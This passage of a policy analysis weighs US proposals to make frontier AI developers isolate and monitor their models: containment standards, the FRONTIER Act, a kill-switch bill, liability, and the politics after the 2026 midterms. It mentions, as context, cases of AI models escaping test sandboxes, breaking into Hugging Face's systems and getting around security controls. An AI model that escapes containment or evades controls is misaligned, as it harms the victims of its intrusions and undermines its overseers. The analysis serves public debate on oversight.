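- Companies would assess a new frontier model's risks when they start training it and when they start using it internally, as well as at release, and would disclose serious incidents.
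- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test and audit models, and officials could block release, training or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
- Every company would have to accept embedded evaluators.
- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, except for safety work, and an agency could extend the wait.
- Officials could block the training or deployment of a model that passed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security.

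The last principle could support a containment standard. For example, if a model can break into well-defended networks, an agency could require the company to isolate it to a stated level before training continues. Amodei would leave the thresholds to a qualified agency such as CAISI and suggests no values for them. Applying the principle would therefore still require an agreed scale of isolation, which engineers lack.

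Baker Botts, describing the October draft, mentions blocking a model's release or use but not its training, whereas Amodei, in his essay, would let officials stop training too. The draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports. Amodei wants federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*), with states free to go further in most areas.

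The two positions on state law can be reconciled, since "most areas" leaves room for exceptions. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's June essay, had also said that any displacement of state law should be "surgical". But the three subjects in the draft are the core of the existing state laws on frontier AI. If a federal law overrode those laws, states could not set stricter rules on those subjects.

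thezvi supports much of the plan but doubts that assessments, tests and embedded evaluators have enough teeth. A company could write a risk report that satisfies the law and tells officials little. The blogger also says that evaluators are already getting less than full employee access, because companies want to protect their intellectual property. These are good reasons to write the evaluators' access into a statute, including a right to see test environments.

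Anthropic has voluntarily adopted some related measures. It now requires its most sensitive models to run on computing clusters with tightly restricted access, Mynavi News reports, and it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei presents such steps as experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Diario TI. Casar, who wants a ban, responded to the essay by saying, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better," as quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

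OpenAI's paper on safety cases is more relevant to containment than the company's blueprint for a federal framework, which argues for government testing. If Congress required the documentation proposed in the paper, a developer would have to explain in writing why its measures to isolate the model would work, but an official would still need the power to reject a bad explanation.

### Who should write the standard?

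A blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation would have the government write the safety standards, while Anthropic's draft would have each developer publish its own safety plan. The FRONTIER Act falls between the two, with officials setting minimum requirements and companies writing the rest.

The argument against detailed federal rules is strong for monitoring tools and software design, because developers know their own systems best and such rules could be out of date within months. It is much weaker for basic isolation, since a hacking test is safer without an internet connection whatever model the company is testing. The government could require isolation and let each developer choose how to achieve it, just as federal officials let chemical plants choose how to meet required results.

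The FRONTIER Act would also give private assessors a large role in setting the standard. Each would propose its own benchmarks and methods when applying for a licence, so two assessors could judge the same sandbox differently, and a developer could hire the more lenient one. To guard against this, the bill would require officials to revoke an assessor's licence if models it approved prove inadequately protected, unless the assessor had identified the problem and the company had failed to fix it.

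The Institute for Security and Technology questions the need to build a private industry of assessors from scratch when there are only about five frontier laboratories. It suggests government assessments could be faster. A government team would also apply one standard to every laboratory, though it would need more staff than CAISI has now.

### Would regulation protect the largest companies?

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, argues that Amodei's plan would let the leading laboratories write the rules and "close the club behind them", according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Terry reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) that the proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic.

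Compliance cost is not the best evidence for this objection. A start-up that makes videos with someone else's model would have no duties under either the FRONTIER Act or Anthropic's draft. A new laboratory that has spent $1 billion in three years can afford an auditor and a sealed test environment.

Anthropic's influence over the rules is a more serious concern. Its draft would restrict the government's power to stop models like its own, and it came four months after the Commerce Department forced two of Anthropic's models offline. Members of Congress should expect a company to protect itself when it drafts a law, but they can still use its technical knowledge, especially if they ask its competitors and critics to comment on the draft.

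The FRONTIER Act has a related weakness. It lets officials raise the spending and computing thresholds but not lower them. Yet researchers keep finding ways to train capable models with less computing power, so a dangerous model may eventually fall below the thresholds. Anthropic's June framework handled this better by proposing a yearly review and a gradual move to thresholds based on what a model can do.

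### Could a president misuse the power to stop a model?

Le Pogam also complains that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on the officials who would have the power to shut it down. This is somewhat overstated, since Amodei wants officials to follow clear procedures. Still, a president could use the shutdown power against a critic.

Anthropic's draft deals with this by requiring a judge's approval. Approval can be quick, because a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing from the company if necessary. The draft's high harm threshold would be a greater obstacle than the need for approval.

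The FRONTIER Act relies more on explanation and disclosure. The Secretary would have to explain an order, tell the company how to get it lifted, and notify Congress within three days. Final orders would be public. These requirements would be a great improvement on the June letters to Anthropic.

Courts could not review a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one, unless the company raised a constitutional claim. If the Secretary let the provisional order expire instead, a company might lose 45 days without getting an ordinary ruling on whether the order was lawful. By comparison, the June controls kept Anthropic's public model offline for less than three weeks. Congress could reduce this risk by letting a judge review a provisional order within days, as it did for emergency orders to close mines.

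The bill also makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That limit might not have prevented the June order, whose stated reason was foreign military intelligence, and a future Secretary could again give a reason other than catastrophe. If Congress passed both bills, the limit could also interfere with the AI Kill Switch Act, since the Homeland Security secretary's orders under that act might rest on the same kind of danger.

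### What if the evaluator is late?

Under the CAISI scheme that the Institute for Security and Technology criticised, a release could go ahead if its evaluation missed the deadline. A deadline stops officials from keeping a product off the market indefinitely by doing nothing, and courts tend to distrust licensing systems that allow such delay. But if missing the deadline means approval, a president who dislikes the law can defeat it by cutting the agency's staff.

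The House bills differ on whether delay by officials favours the developer or the government. Under the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer need not hire an assessor until a year after officials have licensed the first one able to take the work. If officials never license anyone, the duty never begins. A provisional emergency order also lapses if the Secretary doesn't issue a final one in time. A hearing can end on the 40th day after the provisional order, which leaves five days to issue the final one. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a shutdown order stands if officials don't answer the company's appeal within five days.

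The specimen rule would bar a test until an assessor had certified the isolation. A shortage of assessors could delay important safety research, including tests that show whether a model is fit for release. Congress could let the developer turn to a second approved assessor after a fixed period, perhaps at the agency's expense, while still requiring certification before the test begins.

### Could liability do the job instead?

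Two bills would make it easier to sue over hacking by AI agents. Crowell & Moring says Trahan's CLAIM Act and the AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, would create claims against the agents' developers and operators. Depending on the final wording, Hugging Face might then recover its costs without proving that someone at OpenAI intended the break-in.

With liability, Congress would not have to decide how a sandbox should work. A company that expected to pay for every escape would have a reason to find the cheapest way to prevent one, and insurers might refuse to cover a developer that ran hacking tests online. Liability would also be harder for a president to control, since victims can sue whether or not the government approves.

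But what a company pays depends on the harm that victims can prove, which may be much smaller than the danger the company created, as was probably the case at Hugging Face. A modest damages award would give a company little reason to spend heavily on preventing a rare disaster, and a disaster could cost more than the company is worth. A lawsuit also comes too late to close an open connection before a test.

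Amodei wants regulation, but he also argues that "simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability", as quoted by thezvi, who agrees. That liability would give a developer a reason to fix a weakness that its inspector had missed. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would make assessors immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. The immunity might persuade more firms to take on the work. But if an assessor carelessly approved a sandbox and a model escaped and wrecked a hospital's computers, the hospital could not sue the assessor.

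## How likely is binding authority under current politics?

From January 2027, Democrats could pass a containment law with the help of four Republican senators. But President Trump would probably veto a strict one, and overriding his veto would take about 40 Republican votes across the two chambers. Before his term ends in January 2029, Congress is more likely to require incident reports or increase CAISI's budget than to regulate how companies isolate their models.

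### The votes

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026) reported at least 259 House seats for Democrats and at least 173 for Republicans, with one race in Minnesota and two in Louisiana undecided. Democrats and their independent allies will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats. According to NPR's *The midterms were the largest win for either party in 50 years* (2026), 56% of voters chose Democrats for the House and 42% Republicans.

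| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | 259 | 0 |
| End a filibuster in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |

The table assumes that every member votes and every Democrat agrees. If Democrats win all three open races, they will need only 28 House Republicans for an override. The Senate is harder, because they would need 11 Republican senators, a quarter of the Republicans there. Democrats could abolish the filibuster, the delaying tactic that 60 senators can end, by a simple majority, but that would not help them override a veto.

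Bills that haven't passed lapse when the new Congress sits on 3 January. Their sponsors can reintroduce the same text, but it has to go through committee again. In mid-September, Everett and Gold (2026) judged the chance to act before the election essentially gone in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*.

Representative Ted Lieu still wants the AI Kill Switch Act passed in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress. The bill was in the Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). If it reaches Trump in the last days of December, he could block it without a formal veto, because an unsigned bill fails if Congress adjourns before the president's ten days to act on it have passed. Lieu will have more influence in January, since House Democrats have elected him to their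 fourth-highest post.

### What would Trump sign?

Before the election, Trump said he would "veto everything" from a Democratic Congress, according to The Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026). But on 20 November he said he might work with Democrats on healthcare.

His position on AI rules has changed less. In September he said all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", as quoted in CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026). At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle SI" (super intelligence). But he said the technology had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, according to Yonhap's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit*.

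The White House has opposed binding rules even when a Republican wrote them. In February it told a leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill from state representative Doug Fiefia that would have required safety plans and incident reports. The bill faced no opposition in a state House committee but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

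In March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) lists the aims of the White House framework as protecting children, holding down electricity costs, respecting intellectual property, preventing censorship and educating Americans about AI. A containment rule would not obviously serve any of these aims.

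Yet the same administration forced Anthropic's models offline in June, demanded incident reports from every AI company in October and has an FTC investigation under way. These actions seem to reflect a preference for powers that officials can use case by case and drop when they like, rather than a general objection to controlling AI. If so, Trump might resist a statute even if he agreed with its purpose, because it would bind his officials as well as the companies.

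His advisers also disagree with one another. Curi wrote in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (2026) that the Super Intelligence Force had to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions". The Force's report, due around the start of February, may show which faction is ahead. AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) suggests that the group started out leaning against strict rules.

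Some people think Trump could be persuaded. *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats* (McQue, 2026) quotes Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants to ban superintelligence, as saying that Trump "changes his mind every day". *Bill O'Reilly Says Trump Is 'Not Scared' of AI* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that O'Reilly, a conservative commentator, would be surprised if Trump vetoed an AI bill. Both views are guesses. Trump did sign a popular law in 2025 that makes websites remove intimate images posted without consent, including AI fakes, but it doesn't restrict how anyone develops a model.

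### Would containment rules help China?

Trump's main argument against regulation is competition with China. "You're going to have a winner, or you're going to have a loser," he told technology executives in September, as McQue reported. On this view, American developers would have to use time and computing power to comply with safety rules, while Chinese developers could use theirs to build better models. A strict American law might then give the lead to a country that Washington trusts less.

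Monitoring does take computing power, but the objection is much stronger against some parts of the specimen rule than others. Running a hacking test offline would barely slow a company down, while a six-month halt to training could set it back a generation of models. Congress could answer much of the objection by keeping suspensions short and tying them to a specific repair.

Containment can also protect America's lead in AI. A spy who copies a model's weights gets the result of an expensive training run for almost nothing. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours and supports much stricter AI rules, says it "seems entirely possible" that the Chinese government is already stealing weights from American companies. He gives no evidence for this. He thinks Congress could make companies fix their security before they train more powerful models.

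Limits on outgoing connections and credentials make copying harder for both a spy and a model. But preventing theft only partly overlaps with containment, and a law against theft would not necessarily have prevented the Hugging Face break-in.

The administration's chip policy weakens its argument. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, although none had shipped. Supporters of the sales say they keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. But extra computing power would probably help a Chinese developer more than an offline hacking test would hurt an American one.

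### Who wants rules, and which rules?

Democratic leaders want to pass AI legislation, but AP reported on 4 December that there was no clear consensus on the core ideas or on whether federal law should displace state law. AI legislation will also compete for time with a 100-day agenda of living costs and oversight of the administration.

Democrats also disagree about which committee should write an AI bill. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, had not ruled out a select committee on AI as of October. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee chairs have lobbied against one because it would take work away from them. Senator Chris Van Hollen proposed a joint committee of both chambers, but he lost the Senate leadership vote on 1 December to Chuck Schumer, who has not taken a position. Such a dispute can take months of a two-year Congress.

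Several Republicans favour some kind of AI regulation. Senator Josh Hawley co-wrote the AI Risk Evaluation Act. Senator John Kennedy introduced a bill to require developers to install a shutdown mechanism, but the Senate blocked it in September (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). If both senators backed a containment bill, Democrats would need two more Republicans to end a filibuster and nine more to override a veto. In the House, a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus has more than two dozen members from both parties.

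The FRONTIER Act shows how hard it may be to keep Republican support. Lori Trahan has proposed revising it so that states could keep stricter laws. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes when Lau and colleagues wrote, and she may go ahead without him. The House could pass the bill without Republican votes, but it could not override a veto without them. If Trahan kept the original limits on state law to keep Obernolte's support, she could lose Democrats such as Lieu, who has said he would reject a bill that treats federal standards as a ceiling.

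The Computer and Communications Industry Association, which represents large technology companies, wants one national standard. Its chief executive, Matt Schruers, said that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective" (quoted in Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). A short bill on isolation might avoid much of the dispute over preemption, since states' isolation rules are unlikely to conflict, but it would also offer the industry less in return for its support.

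In September, OpenAI published a list of rules it wants Congress to impose on the whole industry. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the list includes stronger cybersecurity, mandatory monitoring for misaligned behaviour, and prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls. The notice requirement would have covered what OpenAI's staff saw in May. OpenAI also asks for mandatory alignment checks before deployment, but these would not isolate a model that never leaves the company.

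Anthropic's requests have varied more, from the narrow draft bill of October to Dario Amodei's broader plan of 30 November. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who led the 2024 study of existing federal powers, says the October draft is the only federal bill Anthropic has supported. He predicts the company will keep opposing strong laws, Common Dreams reported. Congress could test that prediction by writing Amodei's principles into a bill and asking Anthropic to endorse it.

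Money from the AI industry also went to both sides of the debate over AI regulation in the midterm campaign. Leading the Future, a political group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards. Brockman's support for Leading the Future makes it uncertain how hard OpenAI will lobby for its own list.

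Advocates of a ban want much more than containment. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar plan to keep pressing for one, and a group called Irreplaceable has begun a seven-figure campaign, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, to halt all frontier development. Their pressure could make an isolation rule look like a moderate compromise. But some critics, including two AI Futures Project researchers quoted by Common Dreams, think case-by-case regulation would give dangerous work "a stamp of approval". Lawmakers who agree might vote against a containment bill as too weak.

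### What do voters want?

AP and the research organisation NORC surveyed 2,140 American adults on 24–28 September. Sixty-four percent thought AI was developing too quickly, and about eight in ten said keeping AI under human control was an important priority for government. According to IBTimes UK, 31% approved of Trump's handling of AI and 67% disapproved.

In an exit poll on 3 November, 56% of voters called AI and data centres "a crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, Crowell & Moring reported. That figure covers both subjects, and voters also approved more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres, so some of the 56% were probably thinking about electricity bills rather than models escaping containment. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, found in its own poll that 81% of voters wanted candidates who support AI safety, Giella reported, though few people would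 tell a pollster that they oppose safety.

None of these results shows support for a containment standard, because someone who wants human control of AI might favour offline testing, a ban on superintelligence or only a shutdown switch. To measure support for the specimen rule, a pollster would have to describe it and mention a drawback, such as slower progress than China. The existing polls do suggest that few members of Congress would lose votes by supporting such a rule.

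### Routes that need no standalone law

Congress and the states can act without a separate AI bill that Trump might veto, but only some of their options could produce binding rules.

| Route | Elements of authority it could supply | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Annual defence bill | Any of the six | It needs 60 senators and normally the president's signature |
| Spending bills | Staff; conditions on how agencies use money | Money alone gives CAISI no right to enter a laboratory |
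| Hearings and subpoenas | Part of the power to inspect: documents and sworn testimony | Congress cannot order a repair or stop a test |
| Senate confirmations | None directly; nominees can promise to use existing powers | A promise is not binding, and the president can dismiss the official |
| State laws | All six, where the state has a connection to the company or test | Companies can move tests, and federal law can displace state rules |

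The annual defence bill is the most powerful of these because it is a statute, and presidents dislike vetoing military pay. Trump did veto one in December 2020, and Congress overrode him within days. The override shows many Republicans will vote against Trump to protect the bill, but they might not if it included an unpopular AI provision.

The main dispute over AI in this year's defense bill is about chips. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that, as of 23 November, a proposed Senate amendment would have banned exports of some of the most powerful chips to China and other countries, while the House-passed version had no similar provision. Neither chamber's chip proposals would specify how an American developer must isolate a test.

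The bill's future is uncertain. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) describes disputes over total military spending and Iran. Containment has a better chance in next year's bill. Democrats Adam Smith and Jack Reed are in line to chair the committees that write it, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

More money for CAISI is probably the easiest gain. Wiblin suggests including it in a deal on a must-pass bill. But Congress may first pass another stopgap spending bill, which would normally keep agencies near last year's budgets. A better-funded CAISI could hire more engineers, but developers could still refuse to let them in.

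Congressional committees can hold hearings without Trump's signature. Senator Ed Markey joked on election night that Democrats would have to "plant new forests" for the paper their subpoenas would use, Lau and colleagues report. Committees could ask OpenAI for its records on the more than 80 loss-of-control incidents in California's complaint, and ask every developer which models it tests with an internet connection. Wiblin would also ask which models the companies are training now and whether they have withheld embarrassing safety results.

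A congressional subpoena must serve a legislative purpose, so a committee cannot use one just to punish a company. If a company executive defied a subpoena, Trump's Justice Department would decide whether to prosecute, although the House or Senate could also go to court itself to enforce it. Most companies would probably rather negotiate than fight in public. Their answers could supply evidence for a statute, and lying to Congress is a crime.

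States may move sooner. Democrats flipped six governorships, took full control of six more states, and gained attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas, according to Lau and colleagues. Texas matters because developers run large data centres there, and its attorney general can sue without a new AI law. Fiefia plans to reintroduce his Utah bill, but no leading developer is based in Utah. California has the strongest legal connection to the companies. A bill signed there in autumn 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, a year before Trump's term ends.

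On 22 November the National Governors Association said that the federal government should oversee AI risks of national and international scope, while states govern how AI is used in areas they already oversee, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. A model that escapes in California and attacks computers in Ohio is a national risk, so the governors' division would leave containment mainly to the federal government, which is the level of government least likely to act soon.

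### What observers expect

People who follow the issue are more hopeful than they were in the summer, but they don't put a number on the chances. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants mandatory audits, told AP that she saw "real dealmaking potential in the next Congress". Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggested that Democrats align their proposals with the White House framework, but warned that they might struggle to satisfy their own voters while doing so. Crowell & Moring expects bipartisan openings but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

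Wiblin gives the most specific assessment. He thinks an AI bill could probably get 60 Senate votes, but that the votes to override a veto would be "pretty hard" to find without making the rules too weak to be of much use. He sees a better chance of a large majority for mandatory incident reporting, whistleblower protection and kill switches. He advocates strict rules and has reason to hope for more, so his doubt about an override is somewhat more credible.

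A House committee voted 42 to 2 in January for a bill that would tighten congressional control of chip exports, so large bipartisan majorities on AI are possible. But that bill restricts sales to China, while a containment law would restrict American companies. Incident reporting is the part of the specimen rule with the best chance, because the White House already demands reports and OpenAI has asked for a legal duty to make them. The power to stop training has the worst chance, because it conflicts most directly with Trump's argument about China.

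### What might another incident change?

Any answer is conjecture. Wiblin guesses that changing Trump's mind, or winning enough votes to override him, would take another event at least as shocking as the Hugging Face attack. He imagines an escaped model that cannot be fully shut down or that interrupts services ordinary people use.

American financial regulation offers a partial precedent. The energy company Enron collapsed in late 2001 after hiding its debts, and Congress spent months arguing over rival bills. The sponsors of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which tightened the rules for company audits, already had a text ready when the telecoms company WorldCom admitted a huge accounting fraud in June 2002. Only three members of Congress voted against the act, and President George W. Bush signed it five weeks after WorldCom's admission.

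A second serious AI escape could do the same for whichever bill was furthest along. If that bill were the AI Kill Switch Act as introduced, Congress might respond to an escape from a test by passing a law that exempts structured testing. An angry Congress might also write broader restrictions than containment requires.

An incident with an unclear cause might do little to change the politics. In November, outages disrupted Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and CNN. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton said that investigators had ruled out a cyberattack, and Vice President JD Vance said the government did not see a crisis coming, according to Giella. If an escaped model caused similar outages and its developer took weeks to trace the cause (OpenAI took nine days in July), the public might have moved on before anyone knew that a containment failure was to blame.
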